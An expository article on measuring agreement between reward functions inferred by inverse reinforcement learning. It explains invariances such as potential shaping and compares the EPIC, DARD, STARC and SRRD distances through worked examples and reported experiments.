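# Reward Distance and Policy Regret as Measures of Agreement Between Inferred Rewards

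## Background: rewards that look different and rewards that act differently

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that use the behaviour of a person, animal or machine to infer what it is trying to achieve. The result is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action and each of its possible outcomes. Scientists have used IRL to study animal behaviour, and engineers have used it to teach machines tasks whose goals are hard to write down. Economists independently arrived at much the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips on Google Maps.

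Researchers often end up with more than one inferred reward. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, recruited 190 White and 110 Latino residents of the United States for an online cooking game where players could give up time to help a disadvantaged partner, and inferred a separate reward function for each group. *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeated its inference with a different definition of an expert pilot. The two sets of experts overlapped by only 6.2%, yet the rank correlation between the results was 0.91. Inferring a reward from each of two sessions with the same person, a week apart, also produces two rewards to compare. Two inferences rarely give the same numbers, but an analyst learns very little from that alone, because some differences between rewards cannot affect behaviour and others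 reverse it.

### Decisions, policies and returns

Nearly all work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. These probabilities make up the transition function, or dynamics. Another distribution gives the probability of starting in each state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the numerical reward the agent receives when action a takes it from s to s′.

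A policy is a rule for behaving: for every state, it fixes the probability of each action. An agent that follows a policy traces out a path of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of that path is its discounted total reward:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. Because the environment and the policy both involve chance, one policy can produce many paths. The expected return J(π) of a policy π is the average return of these paths, weighted by their probability. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and the policy ordering is the ranking of all policies from highest to lowest expected return.

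In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) write the expected return J(π) of a policy π as a weighted sum of the rewards of all transitions. The weight on each transition is the discounted frequency with which the policy makes it, and these weights together form the policy's occupancy measure. The weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so to see how changing a reward affects behaviour, one only needs to see how it changes these sums.

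### Inference without a true reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward, while IRL looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. This requires a behavioural model, a hypothesis about how the agent's choices depend on its reward. The simplest model assumes the agent is optimal. Because people make mistakes, many algorithms instead assume Boltzmann rationality, under which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). An action's value is the best expected return still attainable after taking it, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. Another common model gives the agent a bonus for keeping its behaviour random, because an agent of limited ability is thought to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin.

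Under any of these models, many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, which is called non-identifiability. The extreme case is the reward that is zero everywhere. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that this reward fits any behaviour of an agent assumed to be optimal, because every policy is equally good under it.

Much of the research on comparing rewards comes from benchmarks, where researchers write down a reward, generate behaviour from it and check how closely an algorithm recovers it. This check is rarely possible outside benchmarks, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) observe in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. With human subjects, even asking them directly may not help, because people may be unable to report their own reward function by introspection. The behavioural model is also at best an approximation,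 and Skalse and Abate have shown in earlier work that some natural preferences cannot be expressed as a reward function. So when two datasets yield two rewards, neither can serve as the standard for judging the other. A measure of their difference must either be symmetric or be reported in both directions.

Gleave and colleagues still see a use for such comparisons. An analyst can cluster rewards inferred by different techniques or from different data, and place more trust in the larger clusters because several methods arrived at a similar answer. This is reasonable if the methods are independent, but algorithms that share a mistaken behavioural model can converge on the same wrong reward.

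### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same number c > 0. Every policy's expected return is then multiplied by c, so the ranking of policies does not change. Scale is also a poor way to compare strength of preference across datasets. In the Boltzmann model, β and the values of actions enter only as a product, so an analyst who assumes a β one tenth as large will infer a reward ten times as large from the same choices.

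Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this change preserves optimal policies whatever the environment's dynamics. The proof is a telescoping sum. Along a path of n steps, the added terms come to

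[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) when it enters s₁. When it leaves one step later, it loses Φ(s₁), which is γΦ(s₁) after discounting. These two amounts cancel, as do those for every other state in the middle of the path. The last term goes to zero as n grows because γⁿ does. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and no policy can influence where it starts. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states. The differences in expected return between policies therefore stay the same, and so does the policy ordering.

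Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case. One obtains it by giving every state the same potential, c/(γ − 1).

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that an additive change of any other form may make a bad policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment. They attributed some well-known failures of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up an agent's training, to such changes. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for each step towards a goal, and loses nothing for stepping back, can keep collecting bonuses by walking in circles. Under potential shaping, it would lose the bonus when it moved away from the goal.

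A reward that Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator shows how much shaping can change a reward's values. It applies when the agent chooses by a softmax rule, the kind of noisy choice described above, with the noise set to a standard level. The analyst sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. This reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, although the analyst has only recorded that behaviour. It is the true reward after shaping, with the agent's own value function (the expected return from each state onward) as the potential. It is good enough for some purposes, because *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that it gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward does, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed.

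S′-redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues introduced, moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability, and the process then ends. One reward function gives 1 in either case, and another gives 2 for x and 0 for y. Both give the action an expected reward of 1, so every policy has the same expected return under either one. The definition also allows any reward for an impossible transition, since such a transition never contributes to a return.

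This invariance is more fragile than the other two because it holds only under the dynamics used to compute the averages. If the probability of x in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the action is still worth 1 under the first reward but is now worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under the second. An alternative action with a certain reward of 1.5 would be better under both rewards before the change, but only under the first afterwards. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, a suitable redistribution under the old probabilities can make the expected reward in the new environment equal to any number.

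The same fragility explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Ng and colleagues show that shaping is harmless in every environment, whereas Rawat and Rust warn in their survey that shaped rewards can produce different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. The survey covers rewards that depend on the state and the action but not on the next state. Writing a shaping term in that form requires averaging Φ(s′) over the possible next states, and that average depends on the original transition probabilities. The result is therefore potential shaping followed by an S′-redistribution, and only the redistribution fails to transfer. An analyst can safely ignore scaling and shaping even if the environment will vary, but can safely ignore S′-redistribution only if the environment is fixed.

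### Three levels of sameness

Two rewards can be the same in three senses, from strictest to loosest: they can assign the same numbers, rank policies in the same order, or have the same optimal policies.

Two rewards with the same values order policies the same way, because expected return is a weighted sum of those values and the weights do not depend on the reward. But rewards with different values can also produce the same ordering. For example, R and 10R rank all policies identically but differ wherever R is nonzero. Skalse and Abate show that, in a fixed environment, two rewards have the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

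Two rewards that rank policies in the same order have the same optimal policies, because the optimal policies are those at the top of the ranking. Here too, the reverse does not hold. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

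The gap between the two lower levels is wide. Skalse and Abate characterize the changes that preserve optimal policies as follows. Choose any new value ψ(s) for each state. The altered reward R₂ must then satisfy, for every state and action,

expected value of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a was an optimal action under the original reward. The best actions have to reach the new value precisely. All others have to fall short of it, but by how much is left entirely open, so a near-miss can become a disaster, and a disaster a near-miss, without any effect on optimal behaviour.

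Two rewards can rank outcomes identically and still order policies differently, because some policies randomize and their value depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes. For example, three outcomes might be worth 1, 0.5 and 0 under one reward and 1, 0.9 and 0 under another. A policy that always yields the middle outcome is worth 0.5 under the first reward and 0.9 under the second. A policy that yields the best outcome with probability 0.7 and the worst with probability 0.3 is worth 0.7 under both, so it is the better policy under the first reward and the worse one under the second. Skalse and colleagues connect this to the classical utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which preferences over gambles determine a person's utilities up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. Similarly, the policy ordering determines a reward up to positive scaling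 and shaping by a potential that is equal across all starting states.

Suppose two rewards order policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same return. Then, according to a result cited in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), there is a pair of policies for which one reward strictly favours the first and the other strictly favours the second. The two orderings therefore cannot differ only in which policies they rank as equal. The size of the loss this disagreement causes has to be measured separately.

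### Why the raw distance between the numbers misleads

A natural first way to measure the difference between two rewards is the Euclidean distance, also called the L₂ distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. As Skalse and colleagues explain in the *STARC* paper, this distance can be large between rewards that rank policies the same way and small between rewards that rank them differently.

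The Euclidean length of a reward R, written ‖R‖, is its distance from the reward that is zero everywhere. R and 10R rank every policy identically, but the distance between them is 9‖R‖, and it grows without limit as the multiple increases. For a very small positive number ε, the distance between εR and −εR is only 2ε‖R‖, yet they rank policies in exactly opposite orders, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other, unless R gives all policies the same return. With ε = 0.001, this distance is 0.002‖R‖, so the equivalent pair R and 10R is 4,500 times as far apart as the opposite pair.

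Rescaling both rewards to a common length would deal with these two cases, but not with shaping. A large enough potential can make two equivalent rewards arbitrarily far apart, and can obscure a real difference between two others. Skalse and Abate raise this objection against an earlier analysis by Hong and colleagues (2023) of how errors in the behavioural model affect IRL, because that analysis used the L₂ distance to define when an inferred reward is close to the true one. A usable distance has to remove the harmless differences first. Canonicalization does this by replacing each reward with one standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only in those ways.

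### Three rewards for three options

In a simple example, an agent chooses once among three options, A, B and C, each leading to one outcome with certainty, and then the process ends. Person P makes such choices in two separate sessions and person Q in one. An IRL algorithm infers a reward from each session.

| Reward | Source | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | P, first session | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
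| R2 | P, second session | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R3 | Q | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Here, a policy is a set of three probabilities, one for each option, and its expected return is the average of the three rewards weighted by those probabilities. Discounting has no effect because nothing happens after the choice. S′-redistribution cannot change any option's reward because every outcome is certain. Potential shaping only adds the same number to all three rewards, because the options share a starting state and a final state has potential zero by convention.

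The three rewards use the same three numbers in different places. The options are ordered A, B, C under R1; A, C, B under R2; and B, A, C under R3, so all three policy orderings differ. Scaling by a positive number and adding a constant both preserve order, so no combination of them can turn one of these rewards into another. P's two sessions still have the same optimal policy, since the best choice is A in both, while the best choice for Q is B.

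An analyst can proceed from here in two ways, one of which is to compare the rewards themselves. A reward distance measures how far apart two sets of numbers remain after canonicalization and rescaling remove the differences that do not matter. The coverage distribution, a set of weights that the analyst chooses, determines how much each option contributes. If all three options carry weight, the reversal of B and C between P's two sessions counts as a disagreement even though P would choose neither of them.

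The other way is to compare what the rewards lead an agent to do. To calculate cross-regret, the analyst takes the best policy under one reward and measures how much return it loses under the other, as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible returns under that other reward. For P and Q, this means measuring how much Q loses if someone uses P's reward to choose for Q, and how much P loses in the reverse case. Worst-case regret is the largest loss under one reward that can result from a change of policy that does not lower return under the other. The best choice is the same in P's two sessions, so whether their rewards count as agreeing depends on which measure the analyst uses.

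## Measuring the distance between two rewards

An analyst can calculate a reward distance directly from two reward functions, without training an agent on either. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose which differences to ignore.
2. Canonicalize both rewards, which removes those differences.
3. Rescale both results to a common size.
4. Choose a coverage distribution, which sets how much each transition counts.
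5. Calculate how far apart the two rewards still are.

In practice the analyst often has to settle the coverage distribution before rescaling, because the size of a reward depends on which transitions count.

The differences that a distance should ignore depend on the purpose of the comparison, because S′-redistribution is harmless only if the environment is fixed. Most published methods remove only scaling and shaping, and differ mainly in the transitions they average over. The choice of transitions hardly matters for a reward that someone wrote as a formula, but it can determine whether the distance is meaningful for a reward inferred from data.

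### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced what they believe was the first method for comparing rewards without training a policy, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It removes scaling and potential shaping. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The lower-case letters stand for the given transition. S and S′ are drawn independently from the same distribution over states, A is drawn from a distribution over actions, and E is the average over these draws.

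Some shorthand makes the formula easier to read. Let μ(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, over all actions and all next states, and let μ₀ be the average of μ(s) over all states. Then

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γμ(s′) − μ(s) − γμ₀.

Shaping R with a potential Φ, whose average over states is Φ₀, changes the reward itself by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). It changes the average μ(s) by γΦ₀ − Φ(s), so the term −μ(s) changes by Φ(s) − γΦ₀. Similarly, the term γμ(s′) changes by γ²Φ₀ − γΦ(s′). These three changes sum to γ²Φ₀ − γΦ₀. The last term, −γμ₀, changes by γΦ₀ − γ²Φ₀, so the total change is zero and the shaping disappears.

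For example, suppose an agent moves between states X and Y with discount factor γ = 0.5 and earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends in Y. We then shape this reward with Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 4.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X→X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X→Y | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Y→Y | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Y→X | 0 | −4 | −0.5 |

With equal weight on the two states, the original reward has μ(X) = μ(Y) = μ₀ = 0.5. The shaped reward has μ(X) = 1.5, μ(Y) = −2.5 and μ₀ = −0.5. For the transition from X to Y, the canonical value is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5 under the original reward and 3 − 1.25 − 1.5 + 0.25 = 0.5 under the shaped one. The canonical values also match on the other three transitions.

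EPIC then measures the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards,

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is their Pearson correlation over transitions from the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores the mean and the scale of each list of numbers, so it takes care of the rescaling step. In the example, the original and shaped rewards have a correlation of 0.6 before canonicalization, which gives a distance of √(0.4/2) = 0.447. After canonicalization the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0.

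Canonicalization also depends on the discount factor. If the same two rewards are canonicalized with γ = 0.9, the original still becomes (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), but the shaped one becomes (0.3, −0.3, −0.3, 0.3). The distance rises from 0 to 1, the largest possible value. This is correct, because an agent with γ = 0.9 would treat these rewards as opposites. Staying in Y forever gives it −1 per step under the shaped reward and +1 per step under the original. An inferred reward therefore means little without the discount factor used to infer it. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos chose γ by cross-validation where the right value was unknown.

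Gleave and colleagues illustrate EPIC with two rewards, Sparse and Dense, for a three-by-three grid of cells. Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, so the EPIC distance between them is exactly 0, even though the two look unrelated when plotted side by side.

Simpler methods can report a large distance between a reward and a shaped version of it. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a simulation where an agent accelerates along a line towards a target, using a reward for being at the target and a shaped version of that reward. EPIC's estimate of the distance was below 0.001. A distance based on the correlation between the total rewards of whole episodes was 0.56, because shaping changes an episode's total by an amount that depends on where the episode starts, and the starting points varied. A third method searched all shaped and rescaled copies of one reward for the copy closest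 to the other. It gave 0.58 because the numerical search was inaccurate.

### What a given distance means

An EPIC distance of 0 means that the canonical rewards have a correlation of 1, so on the covered transitions one is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. A distance of 0.707, the square root of one half, means that they are uncorrelated. A distance of 1 means that they have a correlation of −1, so one decreases in proportion as the other increases.

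The distance is not linear in the correlation. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22. Both distances will seem large to someone used to reading correlations. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, which is well on the side of agreement, not halfway between agreement and opposition.

Each canonical reward is a vector in a space with one dimension per transition, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. The distance D is the sine of half that angle, so a D of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, 0.707 to 90 and 1 to 180. In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues prove that D is also half the straight-line distance between the two vectors after each is scaled to length one. Their proof requires the coverage distribution to be the same as the distribution behind the canonical form, which the original definition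 of EPIC does not specify.

Two goals can have something in common even when the EPIC distance between their rewards is near 0.707. In tests with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Gleave and colleagues compared rewards for running with rewards for doing backflips, and the EPIC distance was about 0.71 for every such pair. The distance based on the correlation of episode returns, despite its flaws, was smaller when both rewards favoured movement in the same direction, a similarity that EPIC did not reflect.

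EPIC is a pseudometric, so its distances satisfy the triangle inequality. This saves work when comparing many rewards, because an analyst can measure each one against a single reference. Any two rewards within 0.1 of the reference are at most 0.2 from each other.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Many IRL algorithms infer one number per state, which makes EPIC much simpler. Suppose the agent receives r(s′) for entering state s′. The average reward for leaving a state is then the same for every state, namely the average r₀ of r, and the canonical form is

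r(s′) + γr₀ − r₀ − γr₀ = r(s′) − r₀.

Suppose instead that the agent receives r(s) for being in the state it leaves. Then μ(s) is r(s) itself, and the canonical form is

r(s) + γr(s′) − r(s) − γr₀ = γ(r(s′) − r₀).

Both results are positive multiples of r(s′) minus a constant, and neither multiplying by a positive number nor subtracting a constant changes a correlation. EPIC therefore reduces to the correlation between the two lists of state rewards, with each state weighted by how often transitions in the coverage distribution enter it. An analyst can calculate this in a spreadsheet, even if one reward applies on entering a state and the other on leaving it.

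The running example is of this kind, because each reward depends only on the outcome. Over the options A, B and C, the rewards are R1 = (1, 0.5, 0) and R2 = (1, 0, 0.5) for person P's two sessions, and R3 = (0.5, 1, 0) for person Q. With equal weight on the three options, each has a mean of 0.5. Subtracting it gives

R1: (0.5, 0, −0.5)
R2: (0.5, −0.5, 0)
R3: (0, 0.5, −0.5)

The squares in each row add up to 0.5. The option-by-option products of R1 and R2 add up to 0.25, so the correlation between R1 and R2 is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

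| Pair | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 (P's two sessions) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R1 and R3 (P's first session and Q) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R2 and R3 (P's second session and Q) | −0.5 | 0.866 |

By this measure, P's first session is as far from P's second session as it is from Q. R2 is R1 with the two worst options swapped, and R3 is R1 with the two best swapped. The formula gives no extra weight to the top of the ranking, so the swaps count equally. After centring, R1 is the sum of R2 and R3, as the rows above show, so it lies midway between them, at 60 degrees from each.

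### The coverage distribution

Those two distances are equal because the options have equal weight. If A carries 80% of the weight and B and C carry 10% each, perhaps because P nearly always chooses A, the distance between P's two sessions falls to 0.35 and the distance between P's first session and Q rises to 0.57. Leaving out an option changes the distances more. Without C, the distance between P's two sessions is 0 and the distance between P's first session and Q is 1. Without A, the first distance is 1 and the second is 0. A reward distance is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports the coverage distribution.

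Gleave and colleagues recommend using distributions that broadly cover all plausible transitions. A state's reward, however extreme, has no effect on the distance if the state has no weight in any of the distributions. In their experiments, they usually sampled transitions from an agent that acted at random. In one experiment, they also used an expert agent and a mixture that switched between the random and expert agents with a probability of 5% at each step. Recorded human behaviour resembles the expert's data because it is plentiful along the paths people take and sparse elsewhere.

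Broad distributions also make the canonical form less sensitive to an error in a single reward. Gleave and colleagues derive how much EPIC's shaping can change when one transition's reward changes. With 100 states, four actions and uniform distributions, an error of 1 in one transition's reward changes the shaping by at most about 0.0025. If that transition's next state had probability 0.1 instead of 0.01, the error would have about ten times the effect.

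### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC requires no knowledge of the environment's dynamics because it draws S and S′ independently, but its averages therefore include pairs of states that no action connects. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward assigns that event an arbitrary value, because nothing like it occurs in the training data.

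Researchers tested EPIC in a simulation where an agent has to reach a goal while balls bounce around it. They shaped the true reward and then replaced its values on physically impossible transitions with random noise, a change that cannot affect behaviour in that environment. The EPIC distance between the resulting reward and the true reward was 0.642. A plain Pearson distance, which uses no canonicalization, gave the same figure, so canonicalization gave EPIC no advantage in this test.

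The same thing happened with a reward that a neural network had learned from realistic transitions, whose EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.690. When Wulfe and colleagues trained another network on the random pairs of states that EPIC uses, the distance was only 0.014. This suggests that the error came from the untrained values.

Whether EPIC's result is wrong in such cases depends on the purpose of the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions might reasonably count as different if a change in the dynamics could make those transitions possible. This defence works for a reward that someone wrote by hand and meant to apply everywhere, but it is much weaker for an inferred reward, because the reward's values on transitions that nobody has ever made contain hardly any information about the person.

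Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses the Pearson distance too but changes the averages:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state that the agent might reach from s with a random action, and S″ is one that it might reach from s′. DARD removes scaling and shaping, as EPIC does, but it requires a model of the dynamics. In the bouncing-ball simulation, with an approximate model that assumes constant velocities, DARD gave a distance of 0 for the reward with noise on impossible transitions and 0.028 for the one learned from realistic data. With a learned model, the second distance was 0.029.

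The last term of the formula uses the reward for moving from a neighbour of s to a neighbour of s′. These states are close together, but there may be no action that leads from one to the other. DARD therefore still queries impossible transitions, though they are fewer and less far-fetched.

DARD can also be unreliable when neighbouring transitions have similar rewards. For a reward r(s′) for entering a state, two of the averages in the canonical form cancel, leaving r(s′) minus the average of r over the states within one step of s. DARD therefore compares each next state with its immediate alternatives. If a robot moves a few millimetres per step and its reward is its distance from a goal, all these alternatives have almost the same reward. The subtraction then leaves tiny values, which small errors in a learned reward can outweigh. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in a maze task and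 advise using DARD only where at least some neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards.

Skalse and colleagues object to the construction itself because its last term depends on s and s′ jointly, which no potential shaping term can do. The canonical reward is therefore generally not a shaped version of the original reward. They point out that it may not even rank policies in the same order as the original, and that applying the formula twice can give a different result from applying it once. They also construct a case where DARD assigns a nonzero distance to two rewards that are both zero on every possible transition. This example relies on a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions, so it matters less when the analyst samples transitions from actual behaviour, as Wulfe and colleagues do.

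### STARC and value-adjusted levelling

Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), for use when the environment is fixed. A STARC distance has the form

d(R₁, R₂) = m( c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)) ).

The function c is a canonicalization that removes both potential shaping and S′-redistribution. It must also be linear, so the canonical form of a sum of rewards is the sum of their canonical forms. The function n is a norm, a measure of a reward's size, and dividing by it removes scale. The function m measures the distance between the two results. If a canonical reward is zero everywhere, the analyst skips the division.

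The canonicalization they recommend for practical use is value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

V(s) is the expected return from state s under the reward R when the agent follows a fixed policy. The analyst can choose any policy, such as one that acts at random. S′ is the next state after the agent takes action a in state s. The result is how much the expected return changes if the agent takes action a once and then follows the policy, instead of following the policy from the start. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the advantage of the action.

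Potential shaping cancels out because it lowers V(s) by Φ(s). In the two-state example, suppose the agent can move to either state at will and the fixed policy picks one at random. V is 1 in both states under the original reward, and 1 in X and −3 in Y under the shaped reward. The step from X to Y has the value 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 under the original reward and 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 under the shaped one. The full list is (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) in both cases, as it was with EPIC.

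VAL removes differences due to S′-redistribution because it averages each action's reward over the next states, weighted by their actual probabilities. EPIC and DARD keep a separate reward for each next state, so these differences remain.

In the running example, a random policy has an expected return of 0.5 under each reward, and VAL subtracts 0.5 from every option, as the correlation did. The distance still depends on the choice of n and m. If both are Euclidean, the distance between P's two sessions is 1, on a range of 0 to 2 that is twice EPIC's scale. The return range, the gap between the best and worst expected return of any policy, is another permissible norm. Using it for n and keeping m Euclidean gives a distance of 0.71 for the same pair. Distances from different methods, or from different members of the STARC family, are therefore not comparable without conversion.

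VAL depends on the dynamics through the average over S′ and the value function V. Skalse and colleagues do not see this as a serious limitation, because computing VAL only requires sampling next states, which they say is always possible in reinforcement learning. It is possible with a simulator, but an analyst who has only recordings of people must first build a model of the environment, and errors in that model carry over into the distance.

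Nyanhongo and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that computing V requires policy evaluation, an iterative calculation that can take about as much work as finding an optimal policy. Avoiding that work was the main reason to compare rewards directly. The objection has some force in large environments, where the analyst has to approximate V with a neural network. But VAL keeps its policy fixed, so it doesn't depend on a search for a good policy, which could fail. In a small environment, V can be computed exactly with little compute.

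### Missing transitions and SRRD

In a ten-by-ten grid there are 10,000 pairs of a starting state and a next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time in four directions can make fewer than 400 different transitions. Even when all the transitions in a formula are possible, some may be missing from the data. Nyanhongo and colleagues study comparisons in which rewards are available only for the transitions in a sample.

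They show the effect on EPIC in an example with eight states and one action. They give every transition a reward of 1, then shape it with random potentials between −20 and 20, using γ = 0.5. The canonical value of the step from the first state to the second should be 0 whatever the potentials are. They drew new potentials 1,000 times and recorded the standard deviation of the value EPIC computed for this step. It was 0 with a complete sample, 2.84 with about 33% of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing. The last two are large compared with the underlying reward of 1.

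The errors arise because the standard estimate computes each average by adding up the rewards it can find and dividing by the number a complete sample would have, so every missing reward counts as zero. If half the transitions out of state s are missing, the estimate of μ(s) removes only about half of Φ(s), and the rest stays in the canonical reward.

Their own method, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), combines the Pearson distance with a canonical form of eight terms:

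C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

Each numbered symbol stands for a set of states in the sample:

| Symbol | States |
|---|---|
| S₁ | those that follow s′ |
| S₂ | those that follow s, except final states |
| S₃ | all states where a sampled transition starts |
| S₄ | all states where a sampled transition ends |
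| S₅ | those that follow S₁ |
| S₆ | those that follow S₂ |

The first four terms resemble EPIC's, but they average over states that follow one another. Because the sets differ, the potentials of S₁ to S₄ no longer cancel. The last four terms remove these potentials and introduce those of S₅ and S₆, each of which appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The last two terms can still involve transitions that are missing from the sample, because a state in S₄ does not necessarily lead to one in S₅. But S₁ is part of S₄, and the sample contains transitions from S₁ to S₅, so the average always includes some sampled transitions. The same reasoning applies to S₃ and S₆. SRRD uses the sampled transitions to determine which states follow which.

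Nyanhongo and colleagues support SRRD with a theorem and simulations, and the simulations are the stronger evidence. The theorem bounds the shaping that remains after canonicalization, relative to the largest size the canonical reward could have. SRRD's bound is one third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. But in the worst cases that determine these bounds, with γ close to 1, the remaining shaping itself can be equally large under all three methods. SRRD's bound is lower because the proof divides by the number of terms in each method's formula, and SRRD's formula has the most. The researchers caution that actual performance may not follow the order of the bounds.

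The simulations used rewards sampled from a function and from a shaped copy of it, in a twenty-by-twenty grid and in a bouncing-ball task. A perfect method would return a distance of 0 between the two. SRRD's distances fell towards 0 with much smaller samples than the other methods needed. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the sample contained less than 10% of all transitions, and EPIC did little better than no canonicalization at all.

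An analyst can fix part of the problem more simply by dividing each sum by the number of rewards actually found. This generally improved the estimates when data were sparse, although SRRD still did better when the sample covered up to about 20% of transitions.

### What each method costs

EPIC, DARD and SRRD use the same sampling scheme. The analyst draws N transitions to compare and M state-action pairs to use in the averages. EPIC's main average is the same for every transition, so the analyst can compute it once. DARD and SRRD average over two sets of states that change with each transition. With N = M = 100, EPIC takes on the order of 10,000 reward look-ups, while DARD and SRRD take on the order of a million.

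| Method | Removes, besides scale | Needs the dynamics? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Potential shaping | No | N × M look-ups, or M² if that is larger |
| DARD | Potential shaping | Yes, as a given or learned model | N × M² look-ups |
| STARC with VAL | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes, at least samples of next states | Evaluating one fixed policy under each reward |
| SRRD | Potential shaping | Only as far as the sample shows them | N × M² look-ups |

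Gleave and colleagues timed EPIC on 25 comparisons among five rewards, in a task where an agent accelerates along a line. A quick version took 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023, and the full version took just under two hours. They estimated that training policies on the same rewards, three times each, would take a little over four hours, about a thousand times as long as the quick version. For an analyst with a few hundred states and one reward per state, computing time hardly matters, because EPIC is then a single correlation.

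### Noise

Estimates can be inaccurate even when every transition is possible and the sample is large. Skalse and colleagues tested VAL on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous positions and movements, where they had to estimate both the value function and the distance by sampling. They used the Euclidean version of STARC, which ranges from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | What theory predicts |
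|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0.90 | 0 |
| Reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 | Small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 (uncorrelated) |
| Reversed reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The shaped copy should be at distance 0, but the estimate is 0.90, which corresponds to 0.45 on EPIC's scale. An analyst who saw only that number would conclude that two equivalent rewards differ about as much as P's two sessions do.

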